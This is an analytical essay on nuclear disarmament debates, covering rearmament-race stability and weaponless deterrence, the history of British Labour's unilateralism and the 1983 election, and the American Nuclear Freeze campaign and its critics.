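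Charles Glaser, an American political scientist, made a similar case in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998). Rendall cites his conclusion that disarmament could make nuclear war more likely, and adds that states racing to rearm would probably have "haphazard command and control". They would be handling new weapons with new procedures during a crisis.

The advantage of winning such a race depends on what the winner can hit. Suppose states A and B start to rearm on the same day. A finishes its first bomb after 30 days and another every five days after that, while B needs 60 days to finish its first. A is therefore the only nuclear-armed state for 30 days, and it has six bombs by day 55. As in the earlier missile examples, each bomb has a four-in-five chance of destroying its target. Any of B's production sites that survives can finish a bomb on its own.

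| | B has 3 exposed sites | B has 20 dispersed and protected sites |
|---|---|---|
| A's bombs by day 55 | 6 | 6 |
| How A aims them | 2 at each site | 1 each at 6 sites |
| Sites B has left, on average | 0.1 | 15 |
| Chance that A destroys every site | 88% | 0 |

If B's sites are exposed, A can probably use the 30 days to keep B from ever getting a bomb, but it has to decide quickly. On day 40 A has three bombs and a 51% chance of destroying all three sites. By day 55 the chance has risen to 88%, but on day 60 the opportunity ends. B can do the same calculation, so it has a reason to attack A's factories with ordinary aircraft in the first month, before anyone has a bomb, or to start building secretly before the next crisis.

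If B has 20 protected sites, A can't win the race by striking. It can destroy about five sites, which leaves B with 15 and a strong reason to use the bombs they produce. A secret head start doesn't change this much. If A begins 20 days early, it has ten bombs before B has any, but B would still have about 12 sites after a strike. The monopoly does give A some leverage, because for a month it can threaten B's cities and B can't respond in kind. But A would have to make its demands knowing that B could retaliate from day 60 and that no attack on the sites would prevent it.

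So Schelling's prediction that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt" holds for the exposed case. It is less convincing for the hidden one, partly because an enemy can't bomb material that inspectors can't find, as in his own refrigerator example.

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist who had described the effects of nuclear war in *The Fate of the Earth*, accepted in *The Abolition* (1984) that nobody could unlearn how to build nuclear weapons. He proposed that states abolish the weapons and agree on how ready each could be to rebuild them. Each state would know that if it broke the agreement, its rivals would rearm too and it would gain nothing. Schell called this weaponless deterrence. Under his plan, states could also keep defences against nuclear attack, which would work much better against a cheat's few bombs than against thousands, and arrange their conventional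 forces to suit defence rather than invasion.

Schell's plan does not depend on trust, which answers the National Institute's objection. It also passes Reppy and Kelleher's test, at least in theory, because a breakout would trigger a response that cancels its advantage. Schelling suggested a similar idea in 2009. Former nuclear powers might make it known that they would respond promptly to any rearmament, or in a crisis all sides might sign a "rearmament agreement" and build minimum arsenals under the inspectors who had been enforcing disarmament. He thought the agreement had only a slim chance of working.

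The political scientist Michael Mazarr proposed a less complete form of abolition in *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1995). The nuclear powers would dismantle their weapons but keep the components and people needed to reassemble a force within days or weeks. No one could then launch on a false alarm. Schelling's objection to storing warheads away from their missiles also applies here. With separate storage, an enemy can disable a missile by destroying the missile, the warhead or the road between them, and if inspectors know where the warheads are, the enemy may know too.

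The main difficulty with rebuilding as a deterrent is that it is most stable when each state has many protected sites that can make bombs, but easiest to verify when each state has few sites and inspectors know all of them. Most abolitionists would see twenty workshops under mountains as an arms programme, and having that many would make it easier to hide another. To make cheating less rewarding, states would have to give up some certainty about whether others are cheating. Schell's supporters can reasonably answer that an undetected bomb or two matters less if other states can build their own, but they can't also promise inspections that catch everything.

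Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) provides some evidence on how much the ability to build a bomb deters attack. He studied countries such as Japan, Germany and Brazil, which have had the technology to make bomb material but have no bombs. He argues that this latent capability can deter an attacker, who may worry that the country will build a weapon in response, retaliate later or turn out to have one already. He warns that it can also provoke an attack.

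Iran's experience fits the warning. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its enrichment plants, although Iran had no bomb. Afterwards inspectors could no longer account for its roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which may have survived because, unlike the plants, it could be moved. However, Iran was alone against two nuclear powers with much stronger air forces, and neither had agreed to let it stay ready to build a bomb. Nobody has tried the arrangement Schell imagined, in which rivals have matching capabilities and an agreement about them.

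### The risk of keeping the weapons

Schelling asked why we should expect "a world without nuclear weapons to be safer" than a world with some. He was right that abolitionists had paid too little attention to this question, but those who want to keep the weapons have to answer it too. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal*, which defended the 2007 call for abolition, argued that supporters of existing forces tend to win "by default" because people demand proof that abolition would be safe but don't demand the same proof for deterrence.

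If the chance of nuclear war is p every year, independent of what happened before, then the chance of avoiding one for T years is (1 − p)^T, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^T. At half a percent a year, the chance of at least one is about 39% over a century. Rendall thinks 1% a year is a reasonable guess for the Cold War, and at that rate the risk passes 50% after 69 years.

These are only illustrations, because nobody knows p, the annual risk of nuclear war. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence about that risk than people tend to think. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war would be 92%. At 0.5% it would be 67%, and at 2% it would be 20%. So the record makes a very high risk unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the risk is one most people would accept or one they would find appalling. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow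 called it a statistical fact that the weapons would go off within ten years. Waltz later mocked him, but the years of peace don't prove Waltz right either. In a lecture, Schelling (2006) called the sixty years without nuclear use either a "stunning achievement" or "stunning good fortune", and the case for keeping the weapons depends heavily on which it was.

It may be wrong to give p a number at all, in which case the formula gives a false impression of precision. Reppy and Kelleher report an argument by the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas that Schelling's theory of deterrence confused risk, which people can estimate and manage, with chance, which they can't. He argued that treating accidents and unauthorised launches as manageable risks made the weapons seem more controllable than they were.

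The annual risk, p, is not constant either. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while in most years of the Cold War it must have been far lower. If p keeps falling, the total risk over all time need not approach certainty. Rendall describes a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin, who started with a risk of 1% and cut it by a fifth every year, which keeps the total under 5%. Rendall considers this far too hopeful, and the result is sensitive to the rate of decline. If the risk starts at half a percent and falls by only 2% a year, the total is about 22%.

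The risk of living with nuclear weapons can also rise. In 2009 Schelling saw "no sign" of a nuclear arms race among the existing powers and did not want to give up the "nuclear quiet" for a tense disarmed world. Since then Russia has invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons, China has more than doubled its arsenal, and New START has expired. These events don't refute his account of what would happen in a disarmed world, but he was comparing that world with an unusually calm year.

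Waltz and Scott Sagan, who had argued for years over whether the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous, took up abolition in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* (2010). Waltz believed the weapons had kept the great powers from fighting and that abolition would make another world war possible. Sagan favoured abolition. He thought deterrence might have been necessary in the Cold War but was a poor guide to a world with more nuclear states and terrorists who wanted a bomb. Waltz's confidence in deterrence is hard to reconcile with the instability argument. If leaders are so cautious that a low chance of losing a city deters them, then state A in the example should be afraid to attack B's twenty sites. If they are reckless enough to attack anyway, it is unclear why they should be trusted with thousands of weapons.

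The comparison also depends on the size of the wars. A nuclear war that grew out of a rearmament race would probably begin with a few bombs, while one between today's nuclear powers could involve thousands. So abolition could make nuclear war more likely and still be the better choice. But conventional war might become more common, and the last world war killed more than 60 million people, nearly all of them without nuclear weapons. Rendall adds that the survivors of a small nuclear war would most likely build large arsenals and never try disarmament again.

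He concludes that the present nuclear powers must rely on deterrence for now and should cut their forces to about 200 warheads each, while states without the bomb should never build one. He does not expect deterrence to last. If governments keep the weapons for centuries, he expects somebody to use them, and he prefers small arsenals because they would leave more of the world intact. Stopping at 200 may not be safe, however. Reppy and Kelleher cite the physicist George Lewis, who calculates that somewhere below 500 warheads, improving missile defences would begin to threaten a state's ability to retaliate. That state would then want more warheads, unless governments also agreed to limit the defences.

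## What happened to unilateral disarmament in British politics?

British campaigners for unilateral disarmament wanted Britain, a middling power, to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Breakout is a problem for a world in which every nuclear power has disarmed, but nobody would have raced to rearm because Britain had, since the United States and the Soviet Union would still have had thousands of weapons. The Labour Party adopted the policy twice and dropped it twice, and many British politicians have treated it as a vote-loser ever since. The evidence from 1983 only partly supports them.

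### The case for going first

Campaigners formed the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) late in 1957, while Britain was testing its first hydrogen bombs, and launched it publicly in February 1958. That Easter, thousands marched from London to Aldermaston, where Britain designs its warheads. CND soon took over the march and made it an annual event.

In 1958, when only three countries had the bomb, supporters of unilateral disarmament hoped that Britain could persuade others not to build one by giving up its own. They also argued that Britain was so small and crowded that half a dozen hydrogen bombs could kill nearly everyone in it, so a British threat to use the bomb amounted to a threat of suicide. An enemy, they thought, would have less reason to attack a country without nuclear weapons. They also thought Britain would lose little security by disarming, because a few British bombers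 made no difference to the balance between the superpowers.

This last claim weakens the first. If the British bomb hardly mattered, Moscow would gain little from its removal and have little reason to offer anything in return. A superpower that disarmed alone, as Erich Fromm imagined, would have taken a much greater risk, but nobody could have ignored it. Britain's example might still have influenced countries considering a bomb of their own. But France tested one in 1960, and it is hard to imagine de Gaulle giving up the bomb to follow the British. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, one of CND's best speakers, later called the campaigners the last imperialists, because they had assumed that the rest of the world would follow Britain's lead.

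The argument that disarmament would stop Britain from being a target had a consequence some supporters did not want. American bombers flew from bases in England, and Soviet planners would have aimed at those bases even if Britain had no bombs of its own. To stop being a target, Britain would also have to send the Americans home. By 1960 CND also wanted Britain to leave NATO, so a proposal to save money on a weapon of doubtful value had become a proposal to change sides in the Cold War, or at least to become neutral.

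Multilateralists would give up British weapons only by agreement with other states. Denis Healey, Labour's deputy leader, said in 1981 that refusing to host American nuclear weapons would upset the military balance in Europe and "make war more likely, not less". Multilateralists also doubted that other states would reciprocate. Speaking for the Conservative government, Lord Avon told the House of Lords that negotiated limits on both sides offered the best prospect of reductions (Hansard, 1982). Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, asked what incentive the Russians would have to agree to anything if Britain announced that it would disarm regardless.

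Heseltine's question was a good one when applied to the American missiles due to arrive in Britain, because negotiators were discussing them in Geneva. It was weaker when applied to Britain's own submarine missiles. The Soviet Union wanted to count those in the talks, but the British government refused, so it had little basis for complaining that supporters of unilateral disarmament were throwing away a bargaining chip.

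### Scarborough and the reversal

At Labour's conference in Scarborough in October 1960, the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, lost on all four resolutions about nuclear weapons, though the World Socialist Movement's *The Leader and the Labour Party* notes that the majorities were not large. Each trade union cast the votes of all its affiliated members as a block, and the biggest unions' blocks defeated him, according to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* (1960). The newspaper described the party's new policy as "complete nuclear disarmament and cold-war neutrality".

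The vote made the two sides look further apart on the British bomb than they were. New Left Review's *Scarborough and Beyond*, which sympathised with the unilateralists, pointed out that Gaitskell had defended an independent British deterrent a year earlier and had since abandoned it. The government had cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, that spring, so there was little left to defend. Gaitskell was fighting for the alliance with the United States and for the American weapons behind it. He promised to "fight, and fight, and fight again, to save the party we love" in the speech he made before losing, which New Statesman's *Hugh Gaitskell, 1960* (2010) reprints in part.

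Labour's MPs re-elected Gaitskell as leader that November by 166 votes to 81 for Harold Wilson. The Campaign for Democratic Socialism helped him by working to win back the unions and local parties. It presented itself as a grass-roots movement inspired by his speech, but Brivati's *The Campaign for Democratic Socialism 1960-1964* shows that its committee included senior politicians such as Tony Crosland and Roy Jenkins, and that they had organised because defeat at Scarborough seemed likely. Several large unions changed sides, and the 1961 conference reversed the vote. Khrushchev may also have helped Gaitskell by building the Berlin Wall that August and resuming nuclear tests in September.

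CND was dividing over tactics by then. Bertrand Russell, its president, had left to lead the Committee of 100, which preferred sit-downs and mass arrests to persuading the Labour Party. In 1963 the superpowers and Britain banned nuclear tests above ground, which removed the campaign's most visible grievance. Wilson became prime minister in 1964 and kept the programme to buy Polaris, an American submarine missile that carried British warheads from 1968.

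### The missiles of 1979

A NATO decision in December 1979 revived the movement. The alliance would station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe, including 160 cruise missiles in Britain, and at the same time offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. It was responding to the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads. By 1983 the Soviet Union had deployed about 351 SS-20s, two-thirds of them aimed at Western Europe, according to the Conservative Research Department's *Labour Manifesto 1983* (1983), a confidential party briefing. The briefing also noted that Bill Rodgers, Labour's defence spokesman in 1979, had supported the NATO decision.

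In a crisis, American crews would have driven their cruise missiles out of the bases on lorries and into the English countryside. This made the danger easier to picture than it was with missiles on submarines. John Major, the future prime minister, represented a constituency close to one of the bases. Major (1981), in *Mr Major’s Speech on Nuclear Disarmament*, defended the missiles but admitted that the government's high profile on defence had given CND "a great boost". CND grew from a few thousand members to around 100,000 by the mid-1980s. Its opponents and supporters disagreed about the size of its biggest march, in London in October 1983. Julian Lewis, a Conservative politician who campaigned against CND, puts the crowd at almost 100,000 in *Britain's nuclear role*, while other accounts give more than 300,000.

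The historian E. P. Thompson tried to answer the complaint that unilateralists asked nothing of Moscow. In April 1980 he and others launched European Nuclear Disarmament, which called for the removal of nuclear weapons from Europe, "from Poland to Portugal", and so opposed Soviet SS-20s as well as American cruise missiles. Its supporters sought out dissidents in Eastern Europe, hoping that citizens of both blocs would press their own governments. This was a better reply than appealing to Britain's example, but the pressure was bound to be unequal because Western governments had to win elections, while Eastern ones could arrest independent peace campaigners.

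### A manifesto with two policies

Labour's conference voted for unilateral disarmament again in October 1980. A Gallup poll that year, cited in *British defence policy* (1987), found that 26% of Labour voters thought giving up nuclear weapons was a good idea, while 61% thought it was a bad one. The conference was also divided in 1982, when the more radical of two disarmament resolutions passed by 3,433,000 votes to 3,401,000. Delegates rejected withdrawal from NATO by about five to one, so the party meant to expel American nuclear weapons while remaining under American protection.

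Labour's 1983 manifesto promised to refuse cruise missiles and to cancel Trident, the American missile the government had chosen to replace Polaris. It also promised both to include Polaris in disarmament negotiations and to "carry through in the lifetime of the next parliament our non-nuclear defence policy". Michael Foot, the party's leader and a founder of CND, could read this as a commitment to scrap Polaris within five years. Healey, who had called scrapping it "crazy" the previous December, could read it as a commitment to negotiate first. The manifesto did not explain what a Labour government would do if the talks failed. The Conservative Research Department noticed this omission at once and fairly criticised it in a hostile briefing.

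Some of the party's best-known figures rejected both readings. In March, James Callaghan and Harold Wilson, the last two Labour prime ministers, joined more than 20 MPs in a group opposed to unilateralism that included every former Labour defence minister still in Parliament, according to NZPA's *Former P.M.s lead revolt*. Two weeks before polling day, Callaghan attacked the policy in a speech. Militant (1983), the newspaper of a Trotskyist group inside the party, reported that a Labour candidate called the speech "a stab in the back".

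### How many votes did it cost?

On 9 June 1983 the Conservatives won a majority of 144 seats with a smaller share of the vote than in 1979. Labour nearly finished third in votes. The Alliance in the table consisted of the Liberals and the Social Democratic Party (SDP), which former Labour politicians had founded in 1981.

| | Share in 1979 | Share in 1983 | Seats in 1983 | Nuclear policy in 1983 |
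|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43.9% | 42.4% | 397 | Buy Trident, accept cruise missiles |
| Labour | 36.9% | 27.6% | 209 | Cancel Trident, refuse cruise missiles, adopt a non-nuclear defence |
| Alliance | 13.8% (Liberals only) | 25.4% | 23 | Cancel Trident, keep Polaris, decide later on cruise missiles |

*British defence policy* suggests defence may have decided the election. It cites a poll that ranked defence second to unemployment among the issues that influenced voters. Of the people who thought of deserting Labour, 42% gave defence as their main reason. In 1979, only 2% of those questioned said defence policy affected their vote.

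The results make this hard to believe. Even if defence caused the whole of Labour's 9.3-point fall and all these voters went to the Alliance, Labour would still have lost by 36.9% to 42.4% had it kept them. It could have won only by taking many votes directly from the Conservatives, whose own share had dropped.

However, *The nuclear weapons issue in the 1983 British general election*, a study of how individuals voted, found that Labour's perceived hostility to nuclear weapons lost the party a considerable number of votes on balance. It also found that people's views on having nuclear weapons differed from their views on who controlled them. Labour might have limited its losses, or even gained votes, if it had campaigned on Britain's lack of control over the American missiles.

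Opinion polls show the same distinction. In October 1983 the polling firm MORI put both questions to the same 1,032 people, as Ipsos' *Grenada, Lebanon and Nuclear Weapons* reports. They opposed getting rid of all nuclear weapons in Britain while other countries kept theirs, by 73% to 25%. They also opposed basing cruise missiles in Britain, by 51% to 43%, and 73% thought the Americans would fire the missiles even if the British government objected. Trust in Washington was unusually low that week because American troops had just invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country.

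In May, the month before the election, MORI had found the public against unilateral disarmament by 72% to 19% but almost evenly split on cruise missiles, with 44% for and 42% against (the cruise missile figures are from Ipsos' *Cruise missiles*). The firm worded the question differently in May and October, so the difference between the results may not reflect a real change of mind. On either date, Labour could have won a contest over cruise missiles but not one over unilateral disarmament.

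Trident seems to have been less popular than cruise missiles, though the evidence is later. A poll in October 1986 found only 13% of the public in favour of buying it. At Labour's 1983 conference the veteran peace campaigner Fenner Brockway claimed that more people had voted to end Trident and cruise than had voted for Margaret Thatcher. He was right about Trident in a sense, because Labour and the Alliance both opposed it and together won 53% of the vote. But his claim fails for cruise, since the Alliance had not decided its position. Many Alliance voters also wanted to keep Polaris, so he could not count them as supporters of disarmament.

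The effect of unilateralism on Labour's support is difficult to separate from the effect of the party's other troubles. Labour was ahead in the polls in the winter after the 1980 conference vote, which suggests that unilateralism alone did not drive its voters away. Its support collapsed during 1981, when the SDP broke away and the party fought over its deputy leadership. But the dispute over defence helped cause the split. Rodgers and David Owen, two of the SDP's four founders, had both written pamphlets against unilateralism and left partly because they had lost that argument.

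The Conservatives' recovery owed something to the Falklands war of 1982, in which British forces retook the islands from Argentina. The party had about a quarter of the vote at the end of 1981 and between 40% and 44% from September 1982, when Labour had between 28% and 35%, according to the Gallup figures in a party memorandum, Britto (1983). Political scientists still dispute how much of the recovery came from the war and how much from an improving economy, with inflation falling fast. Labour did badly even though unemployment, still the issue voters ranked first, had passed three million, which should have helped an opposition. The war also made defence a worse subject for Labour, which complained in its manifesto about the cost of garrisoning the islands and, unlike its two main rivals in theirs, paid no tribute to the forces that had retaken them.

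Defence probably added several points to Labour's heavy defeat. The party's division over the issue may have hurt it as much as the policy itself, because Labour could not explain what it would do with Polaris and its own former prime ministers told voters not to trust its answer.

### Labour gives up the policy

Neil Kinnock, who succeeded Foot in 1983, supported CND and kept the policy, but tried to make it coherent. In 1984 the conference backed a plan to remove nuclear weapons, stay in NATO and strengthen conventional forces, and rejected a proposal to close all American bases. That November the Soviet leader Konstantin Chernenko told Kinnock in Moscow that the Soviet Union would scrap as many missiles as Britain did. Multilateralists had said the Soviets would never reciprocate in this way, although a promise to an opposition leader committed Moscow to very little.

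Labour lost again in 1987, with 30.8% of the vote. The share of people who named nuclear weapons among the country's most important issues had fallen from 30.1% in 1983 to 18.1%, according to RUSI's *Forty years on from the Greenham Common protests*. Yet Labour gained only about three points, which again suggests that defence explained a limited part of its weakness. In December the superpowers signed a treaty to scrap the cruise missiles along with the SS-20, which removed the movement's main target.

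Kinnock told Labour's executive in May 1989 that he would never again argue for giving up nuclear weapons without getting anything in return. That autumn, the party conference accepted a policy review that replaced unilateral disarmament with negotiation. Gerald Kaufman, the party's foreign affairs spokesman, went further in a July 1991 statement preserved in Julian Lewis' *Labour retreats from unilateralism*. He wrote that Britain should stay in disarmament talks until all the thermonuclear powers agreed "completely to eliminate those weapons". This position was still nominally abolitionist, but in practice it let Britain keep its bomb until every other thermonuclear power was ready to give up its own.

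Tony Blair's Labour government proposed a new generation of Trident submarines in 2006, and Parliament approved them in 2016. In July 2026 another Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed £8.4 billion to the next stage of building them, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Defends £8.4bn Nuclear Submarine Investment* (2026). He presented the programme largely as a source of skilled jobs. His defence secretary, Wes Streeting, told the Commons on 30 November that Ukraine showed how reckless unilateral disarmament was, Fakti.bg's *London* reported.

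The comparison is loose, partly because Moscow had kept command of the warheads Ukraine gave up in the 1990s. Ukraine surrendered them in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. It had no alliance to defend it when Russia broke its assurances, whereas Labour's policy in the 1980s would have kept Britain in NATO. Streeting's example is better evidence against trusting a nuclear neighbour's promises, and it is also a reason to distrust Chernenko's offer.

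Public support for unilateral disarmament has changed less than Labour's position on it. A recent survey reported by The Independent found 23% in favour, the same share that MORI found in January 1983 in Ipsos' series *Nuclear weapons and disarmament*, although the two surveys asked different questions. Support for multilateral disarmament fell from 69% in 1990 to 56%.

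## Was the Nuclear Freeze a middle path?

In October 1980, while the Labour Party was voting for unilateral disarmament, American campaigners were organising for a Nuclear Freeze that would apply equally to both superpowers. The two would stop expanding and improving their arsenals, keep their existing weapons for the time being, and then negotiate cuts. At the campaign's height, about three-quarters of Americans supported the proposal in polls. But many arms controllers thought it would do harm, some abolitionists thought it conceded too much, and Congress never passed a binding version.

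### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the proposal, started work in 1968 as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that negotiators had failed to agree on a full test ban because the United States insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow only three. According to a book excerpt from Macmillan, she wondered why they hadn't settled on five. She later studied military policy at MIT and founded a research institute in Massachusetts.

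In 1979 the Senate was resisting SALT II, a treaty that capped American and Soviet missiles and bombers. Forsberg thought the treaty was weak because it stopped none of the new weapons that either side had planned, and she was amazed that even this was too much for its opponents. The peace groups were small and divided. Some opposed a single missile, while others wanted total disarmament. That December she told a conference of about 600 activists to unite behind one demand between these extremes. People were "turned off by unilateralism", she recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987), and neither small demands nor utopian ones moved them to act. Some groups already wanted the United States to halt production alone. Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* quotes her advice to make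 the halt bilateral, so that "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," which appeared in April 1980, asked both countries to adopt a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft meant to deliver them. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* sets out the details she developed later. Both governments would stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, stop test explosions, stop assembling warheads, and stop testing and building missiles. They could repair what they had and replace a worn-out missile with another of the same type. They could also build new submarines, one for one, if these carried existing missiles. Aircraft that could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs were harder to deal with, and one of her suggestions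 was to leave them out and control only their warheads.

The freeze went further than SALT II, which would have let both countries keep improving their weapons within its limits. Forsberg compared such agreements to a glove that negotiators fitted around what the two sides already planned to build. A freeze would have stopped the MX, an American missile with ten accurate warheads, and any Soviet response to it. But it would have left each side with its existing 20,000 to 30,000 warheads and its policy of deterrence. SALT II, by contrast, would have required the Soviet Union to scrap some of its forces.

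Forsberg wanted abolition, though not soon. In a later interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, she called deterrence a threat to commit genocide and compared her own generation with people who had opposed slavery a century before it ended. She expected disarmament to take at least 25 years, and possibly more than 50. She conceded to the defenders of deterrence that she did not trust the superpowers to keep the peace without nuclear weapons until they used their conventional forces differently. They had gone to war in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where they ran little risk of fighting each other. Schelling might have agreed with much of this, but Forsberg still wanted to reach zero and saw the freeze as the first of many stages.

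### From town meetings to Central Park

Randy Kehler, an organiser in western Massachusetts, had heard of a similar proposal that Senator Mark Hatfield wanted to attach to SALT II, and thought he could discuss it with his neighbours. He and other activists put it on the ballot in three state senate districts in November 1980. It won by about two to one, according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randy Kehler, 1987* (1987). It also carried 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day, although his party's platform called for military superiority over the Soviet Union.

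In 1981, "15 or 18" Vermont towns and three in New Hampshire voted for the freeze at their annual meetings, an organiser recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Arnie Alpert, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987). The national press paid little attention until the following March, when hundreds of Vermont towns considered the freeze on a single day. On 10 March 1982, Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a freeze resolution. A poll in April found that 74% of Americans favoured a verifiable freeze by both sides and 18% opposed it. On 12 June, during a UN session on disarmament, between 750,000 and a million people gathered in New York's Central Park. Kehler admitted that not all of them had come for the freeze, but the rally's slogan was "Freeze and reverse the nuclear arms race".

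That autumn about a third of the American electorate could vote on some version of the proposal. Kehler counted victories in nine of ten states, while other accounts give eight of nine because they leave out Wisconsin, which voted in September instead of November. Only Arizona voted no. In California supporters spent about $2 million on advertisements, opponents put the actor Charlton Heston on television, and the freeze passed by 52% to 48%. A Newsweek poll that spring had found 60% in favour of a freeze, though 43% had never heard of the campaign for one. Evidently many people liked the idea when a pollster described it but hadn't thought about it much.

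### What Congress did to it

The wording of the freeze proposal had softened before Congress voted on it. Forsberg had called for a halt, but the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution asked the two governments to "decide when and how to achieve" one. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze by 204 votes to 202 and passed an alternative, backed by the White House, that called for reductions before a freeze. Freeze supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 seats in the November elections. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

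By then its opponents had attached so many amendments that they claimed victory too. The resolution made a freeze one objective of Reagan's START negotiations on strategic weapons. It called for a vigorous programme of research and "safety-related improvements" to American forces, and would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set period. The House made the freeze broader than Forsberg's in one respect, by adding defences against bombers. Kehler thought the core of the proposal had survived. Perhaps it had, but the resolution was not binding, and a president could have satisfied most of it by continuing to negotiate while building new missiles.

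Three weeks later the House voted for the MX by a large majority. Activists used the term "freeze phonies" for members who had supported both the resolution and the missile. Kehler later guessed that fewer than 100 of those who voted for the freeze, and maybe only 50, thought it was a good idea.

Kennedy's freeze amendment lost 58 to 40 in the Republican-controlled Senate on 31 October 1983. Several moderate senators preferred a rival plan called the build-down, which let a country deploy new warheads if it retired old ones, at first two for every new one. If the United States deployed 100 MX missiles carrying a total of 1,000 warheads, it would have to retire 2,000 older warheads. Its total would fall by 1,000, but it would have 1,000 more of the accurate warheads that worried Forsberg. The administration wrote a more complicated version into its START position, and the sponsors withdrew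 the plan from the Senate before a direct vote.

| Proposal | New weapons | Reductions |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | Mostly allowed, under ceilings | Some, mainly Soviet |
| Forsberg's Call (1980) | Stopped on both sides | Negotiated after the halt |
| Kennedy–Hatfield resolution (1982) | Stopped once both governments decide "when and how" | Negotiated after the freeze |
| White House alternative (1982) | Allowed until forces are lower and equal | Before any freeze |
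| House resolution (1983) | Stopped if START produces a freeze | After the freeze, which ends if they come too late |
| Build-down (1983) | Allowed in exchange for older warheads | A result of modernisation |

In December 1983 the campaign asked Congress for a legally binding ban on spending to test warheads or to test and deploy new ballistic missiles, for as long as the Soviet Union also stopped. Members could no longer vote for both the freeze and the MX missile, and the freeze lost supporters in Congress. Kehler came to think the campaign had been wrong to divide its demand into pieces that Congress might accept. He argued that lobbyists have to work with the votes available, but a citizens' movement should hold out for everything it wants.

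### Objections from both sides

Reagan's main objection was that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would make permanent. The Soviet government had rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze in 1964 on the same grounds. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted at least 19 new or upgraded Soviet strategic missiles since 1971, against three American ones, in *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982). Supporters of the freeze replied that the two sides were roughly equal overall, because the Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles while the United States had more strategic warheads, many of them on submarines. The supporters had the stronger argument about deterrence, since a Soviet attack on every American silo would still have left thousands of warheads at sea.

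Some arms controllers accepted that the forces were equal but thought it unwise to preserve them as they were. They argued that land-based missiles on both sides were already vulnerable and that a freeze would forbid remedies such as the Midgetman, a small American missile with a single warhead. Forsberg's supporters answered that most of the weapons on order, including the MX and the more accurate Trident II submarine missile, would make the problem worse.

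Both arguments can be right, depending on when the freeze begins. In the earlier example, each side had 100 missiles with three warheads each, and an attacker aimed two warheads at every silo. If each warhead destroys its target half the time, 25 missiles survive, carrying 75 warheads. If accuracy improves until a warhead succeeds four times in five, only 4 missiles survive, carrying 12 warheads. A freeze before this improvement protects the victim's ability to retaliate. A freeze after the improvement does harm, because it stops both sides from moving their 300 warheads onto 300 single-warhead missiles. If they could make that change, an attacker would have to use its whole force to aim one warhead at each silo, and about 60 of the victim's missiles would survive.

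The superpowers in 1982 were somewhere between these two cases. Their land-based missiles had become accurate enough to threaten silos, but their submarine missiles mostly had not. The freeze's ban on missile tests also counted in its favour, because without tests both sides would slowly lose confidence in their missiles. That loss of confidence would matter more to a government planning a first strike, which needs nearly all its missiles to work, than to one that needs only a few to reach their targets.

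Critics also pointed out that Forsberg's freeze did not limit air defences or submarine-hunting, so the United States would have to rely on ageing bombers and submarines while Soviet defences improved. Her supporters answered that the Air Force expected the B-52 bombers it had received by 1962 to last into the 1990s and perhaps beyond. The B-52s are still flying, but the Air Force has since equipped them with cruise missiles that a freeze would have stopped.

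The administration said that nobody could verify a freeze on production. Forsberg's side argued that a complete halt would be easier to check than a quota, because any new missile would be evidence of cheating. They would have relied on satellites, some inspections on the ground and the methods that international inspectors already used at civilian reactors. They also argued that cheating would gain little, because a few secret warheads would hardly matter beside 20,000 others, which was a real advantage of a freeze over abolition. But even some experts who had defended the verification of SALT II doubted that inspectors could monitor warhead assembly, or small missiles and aircraft with both nuclear and conventional uses, without access that neither government would grant. These experts also expected the negotiations to take years, while SALT II had been signed but still not ratified.

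A freeze would also have stopped the American missiles due in Western Europe in 1983, while leaving the Soviet Union with about 600 missiles that could reach American allies. Forsberg's supporters answered that Europe's security depended on the overall balance between the superpowers. This would not have reassured the West German government, which had asked for the missiles because it doubted that the overall balance protected it.

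Reagan told audiences that he wanted to go further than a freeze and reduce the number of weapons. Forsberg complained that he called her proposal both too ambitious and not ambitious enough. She said that she had never meant to keep the existing arsenals, and that he was offering token cuts that would let every new type of weapon go ahead. Reagan's START proposal would have cut missiles substantially, so "token" was unfair, but she was right that it would let the new types go ahead.

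Some abolitionists agreed that the freeze was too modest. Kehler recalled that there were always people outside the campaign who saw the idea itself as co-optation. Supporters praised the freeze for preserving parity, which was an odd thing for opponents of nuclear weapons to praise when each side had more than 20,000 warheads. Forsberg replied that listeners became hopeless if campaigners described only the danger of nuclear war, and that a concrete first step gave them something to do.

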